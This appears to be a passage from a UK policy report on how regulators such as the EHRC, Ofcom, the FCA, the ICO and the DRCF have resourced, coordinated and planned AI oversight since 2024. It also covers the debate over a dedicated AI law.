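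The EHRC doubted, however, that it could do much more. Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* quoted its complaint that the five principles "lacked sufficient emphasis on equality and human rights". The EHRC would use them in its existing enforcement and advisory work, but had "no plans" to write dedicated guidance on them during its current strategic plan, because that would have meant moving money from other work. It recalled the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted innocent branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software, and pointed out that current AI systems are far more powerful and complex.

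### What the staff numbers show

Ofcom, the FCA, the Bank and the MHRA all gave staff numbers, but they counted different things. Ofcom counted AI experts in its data and technology teams. The FCA counted the data scientists it had recruited, who may have spent some of their time on the FCA's own tools for finding scam websites rather than on banks' use of AI. Only 30 of the Bank's 82 data scientists worked in the PRA.

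The MHRA counted staff for the two kinds of work separately. It had about three full-time staff regulating AI medical devices and about 15 working on AI for its own services. It expected the first group to grow to about 7.5 during 2024/25, with two of the posts paid for from money it had received in the 2023 budget.

None of the four regulators gave a total budget for AI. Ministers had wanted regulators to compare the staff they had with the staff they needed, and the MHRA's forecast came closest to doing this. Woods and Breeden said a total would be hard to calculate because people throughout the Bank contribute. For instance, about 40 had worked on the 2022 discussion paper. Both expected no change in the resources for regulating firms' use of AI.

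Gaps in the plans were a problem because ministers meant to use the plans to help decide whether a statutory duty was needed. The EHRC said plainly that it was short of money, but the other regulators' figures did not show whether the FCA had enough people to examine lenders' models or whether Ofcom needed more than its 60 experts.

### Promises kept and later plans

The financial regulators kept their most specific promise by running a third survey of AI in financial services in 2024, and Breeden and Woods (2026) announced a fourth for 2026. The Bank had said only that it was considering an AI consortium, but it set one up with the FCA in May 2025. Its members are studying problems such as dependence on a few model providers and how AI could spread shocks through financial markets. The FCA's idea of an AI sandbox led to a Supercharged Sandbox and a scheme called AI Live Testing, both running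 by April 2026. Most firms at the Bank's discussions in late 2025 saw no need for the Bank to add its own sandbox.

These promises were relatively easy, since surveys, forums and test schemes require no new rules. The Bank also said in 2024 that it was considering how to deal with fragmented data rules, but its 2026 letter does not mention the subject.

The EHRC's output was more modest. By March 2025 it had published six case studies on how councils can meet the public sector equality duty when they buy and use AI (Ali-Adib, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*). They are useful to councils but less so to private employers that use AI in recruitment, although AI in recruitment had been one of the EHRC's priorities for the year.

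Ofcom has updated its plan every year. In the 2025/26 edition, it found that the three risks it had named in 2024 were still the most relevant, as WiredGov's *Ofcom’s Strategic Approach to AI, 2025/26* reported. Ofcom (2026) published the next edition on 4 June 2026. The ICO issued a strategy on AI and biometrics in June 2025. The FCA now says on its website that it does not plan extra regulations for AI.

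Ministers in the next government made a second request on 28 January 2026. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, asked regulators for new plans by May and annual reports after that (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). They wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that allow for products changing after approval, and sandboxes where useful. They also asked regulators to consider making anonymised or synthetic data available to AI developers. The annex to the 2024 letters had concentrated on risks, while this request was mainly about growth, although the ministers did ask regulators to help people adopt AI safely. They did not mention the five principles and no longer asked for staff numbers or budgets.

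The Bank replied on 1 April, and the ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, describing its progress on the 2025 strategy and its plans for the following year. The letter went to 19 regulators, listed in the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026). Ten of them, counting the PRA as part of the Bank, had published plans in 2024. The other nine included the Care Quality Commission, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Environment Agency. Ofcom was not on the list but published a new plan. Ministers also left out the EHRC, which had offered to lead on fairness, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

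## Gaps in powers, money and coordination since 2024

A regulator can fail to act on an AI harm because it has no legal power over the company responsible, because it has no staff able to use its powers, or because it shares the problem with other regulators and nobody brings them together. Granting a new power usually requires an Act of Parliament, staff require money, and coordination requires someone with the time and authority to arrange it. In February 2024 DSIT offered something towards each: a review of regulators' powers, £10 million for skills and tools, and a central function with two more phases of guidance to come.

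### The promised guidance and the end of DSIT

Phase two was due by summer 2024. Labour won the general election on 4 July, and DSIT appears never to have published phase two or phase three. Regulators therefore did not get the advice DSIT had promised on AI developers outside their remits.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. Online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Science and innovation joined business and trade in an enlarged department. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan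 becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The fact sheet does not mention AI regulation, but in practice Narayan is accountable for it. When a House of Commons committee chair asked about the government's approach to regulating AI that September, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office.

It is less clear what became of the central function. The fact sheet does not mention the team or the register of AI risks that the team was supposed to keep. Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, did not mention them either when the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him in February 2026 how the government looked for gaps in regulation. He described talking to the public and to civil society groups, and routine reviews within each area of law, according to the uncorrected transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Officials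 may still be doing some of the central function's work.

The reorganisation may have made that work harder. Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, for the Institute for Government think tank, that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. The AI minister's responsibilities now span two departments, and neither runs those services. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026).

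The move has some merit, because the Cabinet Office is at the centre of government and Dunlop accepted that DSIT had at first struggled to influence other departments. But she also pointed out that the Government Digital Service had struggled to change them when it was based in the Cabinet Office.

### Powers and the missing gap analysis

A regulatory gap is an AI harm that no regulator has the remit or the powers to deal with. Finding these gaps systematically requires listing the harms AI can cause and checking which regulator, if any, could act on each. The Commons science committee asked the government for such an analysis in 2023, and DSIT agreed in February 2024 to review regulators' powers. The committee asked again in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for the election. Liz Kendall, technology secretary in the Labour government, later promised legislation to fill any gaps.

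On 25 February 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan whether anyone had finished the analysis. He replied that he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. When she asked whether every regulator had at least reviewed its own field, he said he could not speak for regulators outside his department's responsibilities and offered to write to her. He agreed with her suggestion that he was confident about gaps within DSIT's areas but not elsewhere.

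Narayan said in defence that the government starts from harms and does not treat AI as a category of its own. He hoped that the privacy regulator would look for harms to privacy, whether or not AI caused them, and that the equality regulator would do the same for discrimination. This division of work is reasonable and follows the white paper's view that risk depends on how people use AI. But it does not replace a gap analysis, because regulators that check only for harms within their own remits will miss those that fall outside every remit.

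He gave AI chatbots as an example of a gap that ministers had found. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services on which users encounter each other's content, to search services and to some pornography services. A chatbot that does not connect users with each other or search the live internet can fall outside all of these. If it encourages a teenager to self-harm, Ofcom may have no power under the Act, although it could act if the same words appeared on a social network. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights three weeks earlier that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within its remit.

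Ministers asked Parliament for powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring such chatbots under the Act. Narayan said the gap was largely theoretical because the Act already covered most of the risk, but that ministers wanted to be able to close it quickly. Ministers had also decided to make developers criminally liable for models that can create child sexual abuse material.

The chatbot case shows that ministers can act quickly once a gap is well known. Members of both Houses had raised it, and bereaved parents had campaigned on online harms more generally. But someone wrongly refused a bank loan because of a flawed model may never learn that a model was involved, and so is unlikely to campaign about it. Ministers who wait for complaints will tend to miss such harms.

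Regulators differed on how much power they lacked. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the committee that it had sufficient powers to intervene when AI developers or users broke the basic data rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was also about to give it powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. But he acknowledged that some existing rights are hard to apply to AI. For example, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, but the company may be unable to remove it from a trained model. The ICO then has to decide whether a filter that stops the model from revealing the data is good enough.

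Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, considered healthcare well regulated and social security less so. She gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, which had used AI to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the parents had not left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland and across the land border, so the travel data did not show their return. The EHRC can enforce equality law against private companies as well as public bodies, but the Human Rights Act applies only to public bodies.

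Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can stop a company from releasing an AI product. Stephenson and Malcolm both confirmed this to Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, who compared AI with medicines and asked why AI had no equivalent of a medicines regulator. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has no veto. When Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a system, he pointed to the conditions that the 2025 Act sets for automated decisions. These require a bank to offer safeguards to applicants it refuses, but do not require the ICO to examine the bank's model first. Narayan conceded that in most areas regulators check compliance after release.

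Not every use of AI needs approval in advance. A bank can reconsider a refused loan and pay compensation, and requiring approval for every credit model would slow down lenders whose models work well. Advance approval is more valuable where harm is irreversible, which is why manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices already need an independent assessment before sale. A gap analysis could have helped ministers decide which other uses of AI should require approval in advance.

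### Money and staff

The Commons science committee judged in May 2024 that the £10 million was "clearly insufficient". At least 13 regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. An equal split would have given each of them less than £800,000, enough to employ a few specialists for a few years.

Some regulators need the money much more than others. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and that it had the resources to keep pace. Ofcom's plan two years earlier also gave a figure of about 60 specialists. Narayan said in February 2026 that Ofcom was hiring many more machine learning engineers. Both statements could be true if Ofcom changed how it counts or did most of the hiring before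 the 2024 plan, but the published figures do not show growth since then.

The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which Stephenson described as the minimum it then needed to perform its legal functions. It was still £17.1 million when she gave evidence, although she expected a small cost-of-living rise in the next financial year. She said the budget had fallen by 35% over ten years, presumably after inflation. That is equivalent to a loss of about £6 million a year, while DSIT's £10 million was a single package for all regulators. Meanwhile, the EHRC's duties had grown to include enforcing gender pay gap reporting rules.

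Much of the difference comes from how each body is funded. Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, so its income can grow with its responsibilities. The EHRC depends on the government for its budget. As a result, the EHRC, which wanted to lead on fairness and has the widest remit over discrimination, was among the regulators least able to investigate an algorithm. Giving it more legal powers would achieve little until it had the money to use its existing ones.

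Malcolm was more guarded about the ICO. He said it could "always use more to do more" but worked within its budget by concentrating on cases where it could have the most effect. This is sensible for a regulator that covers the whole economy, though it means that some breaches go uninvestigated.

The government has since created an AI capability fund for regulators through its Regulatory Innovation Office. Narayan mentioned the fund to the committee in February 2026 but did not give its size. Lord Murray of Blidworth, another committee member, had asked whether the existing routes to redress could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan replied that he worried people using AI to cause harm would automate faster than the regulators trying to stop them. He had already told Lord Murray that some routes worked much better than others and that he wanted to improve them all. The guidance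 told regulators to point people to existing routes, so the principle of contestability depends heavily on whether those routes can cope.

### Joining up the regulators

Most of the existing coordination comes from regulators themselves, mainly through the DRCF, which the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom set up before the white paper. In April 2024 it opened an AI and Digital Hub, where a company could send one question and receive a joint answer from every member whose rules applied. The advice was free, informal and non-binding. To qualify, a product had to be innovative, offer some public benefit and fall within the remits of at least two of the four regulators.

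The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the year-long pilot received 30 applications, gave full answers to nine companies and partly helped another 11. The target was to answer within eight weeks, but the full answers took between 93 and 169 days, roughly two to three times as long.

Some of the delay came from applicants who had not worked out what to ask, and some from regulators that were still writing the relevant guidance. The rest came from regulators having to agree on each answer. One regulator led, but all those involved had to approve the text through their own procedures, and they differed on how much risk they would accept in giving advice. The DRCF acknowledged that it had not yet achieved its aim of fully cohesive answers.

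Companies that received help still valued it. One told the independent evaluators that it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which rules existed. Another made the UK its priority market after getting its answer. The pilot also published eight anonymised case studies for other companies to use. These are real benefits, but 20 companies are a tiny share of those building products with AI, and most applicants were small firms without a large legal department. The evaluators recommended continuing the pilot and expanding it modestly. The DRCF has since moved to a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. The DRCF reported that participating companies wanted common standards and a consistent approach across regulators. Businesses had made much the same complaint before the white paper.

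Personal AI agents then tested the four regulators at short notice. These agents carry out tasks for their users, such as comparing products and buying one. If an agent recommends the wrong product, misuses the buyer's bank details and moves her savings to a worse account, the CMA, ICO and FCA could all have an interest. On 30 October 2026 the four regulators used the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) to explain how existing law applies to such agents. On 16 November they sent a joint letter to the chancellor, the culture secretary, the business secretary and the AI minister, setting out what they expected of companies (DRCF, 2026). The list of recipients gives an idea of how many departments now share the subject.

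The regulators complained in the letter that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Tom Loosemore, a former senior official in the Government Digital Service, thought the regulators had been quicker than the government. To his knowledge, no senior figure had published a position on what should happen when agents use public services on people's behalf, for example to claim a benefit.

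Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. The CMA (2026) published a statement the same day, reminding companies that consumer law applies to agents as to any other product. Companies must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. The CMA had issued guidance on agents earlier in the year.

This was faster and more concrete than anything the central function is known to have produced, and the regulators did it without a statutory duty or a new regulator. It also shows the limits of voluntary coordination. The DRCF could ask companies to talk to regulators early, but the letter shows that some had not. The DRCF also includes only four of the regulators concerned with AI. The EHRC and the MHRA are not members, although Breeze mentioned a single joint project with the EHRC on fairness. Nobody has the job of bringing together, for example,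 the MHRA, the ICO and the EHRC when a diagnostic tool works badly for one ethnic group.

### Whether to legislate

The Labour government kept the existing regulators in charge. It confirmed this in January 2025 in its reply to the Commons science committee, and published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* the same month. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, wanted ministers to fund regulators' AI skills and make them report every year on how they had helped innovation. Ministers followed the advice on reporting in January 2026, when they asked for annual reports. Clifford was as concerned about regulators blocking useful products as about their failing to stop harmful ones, and he suggested that ministers might empower a central body with a higher tolerance for risk if regulators proved too cautious.

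Labour had separately promised in its manifesto to legislate on the most advanced, or "frontier", models, but the bill did not appear. In October 2025, a witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that even the consultation on the bill was late. The witness expected the bill to cover only future models and to do little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a much wider law in September 2026, after ten evidence sessions. It objected that developers can pass liability to deployers, and found that existing law left gaps and that no single body coordinated the regulators. The committee's proposals, summarised in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), would give companies obligations based on their role in the supply chain and the seriousness of the risk. Parliament would ban some uses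 of AI and require advance approval for others, while low-risk systems would face few requirements.

The committee also wanted a single AI regulator, independent of government, that could issue codes of practice and punish companies. People could take their concerns about AI to it without working out which regulator was responsible. In the loan example, the new body could investigate the software company while the FCA dealt with the bank. This would help with the supply-chain problem, which the existing regulators cannot solve by cooperating because there may be none with power over the company. But a new regulator would also create another boundary between regulators to manage. If the bank had retrained the model on its own customers' data, both regulators could claim the case.

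The regulators who gave evidence neither rejected a new body nor asked for one. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to it. Stephenson thought the government should first give existing regulators enough money, including for working together. This makes sense for the EHRC, whose main problem is its budget, but more funding would not bring developers within the FCA's remit.

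Ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK signed in 2024, would probably not settle the matter either. Stephenson and Malcolm both understood that it would bring existing standards together without giving regulators significant new powers. In February 2026, Narayan saw no major obstacle to ratification but said it was still an open question how far the convention's obligations would extend to private companies.

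The government's deadline for answering the committee's report passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan had written that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

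In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more definite, telling the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models and was not something any one country could pass (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Losing access is a plausible concern if a law required foreign developers to submit their models for approval, because most of the leading developers are American and could release a model in the UK late or not at all. Some of the committee's proposals would carry that risk.

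But frontier model safety, which the Commons report *Guardrails for growth* took up in November 2026, is separate from how the FCA supervises a bank or the EHRC investigates an employer. Publishing a gap analysis or raising the EHRC's budget would give no AI company a reason to withhold a model from Britain. Neither would the duty to have due regard that ministers put off in 2024, since it would bind regulators, not developers. Reynolds's objection therefore does not explain why ministers have not taken these smaller steps.
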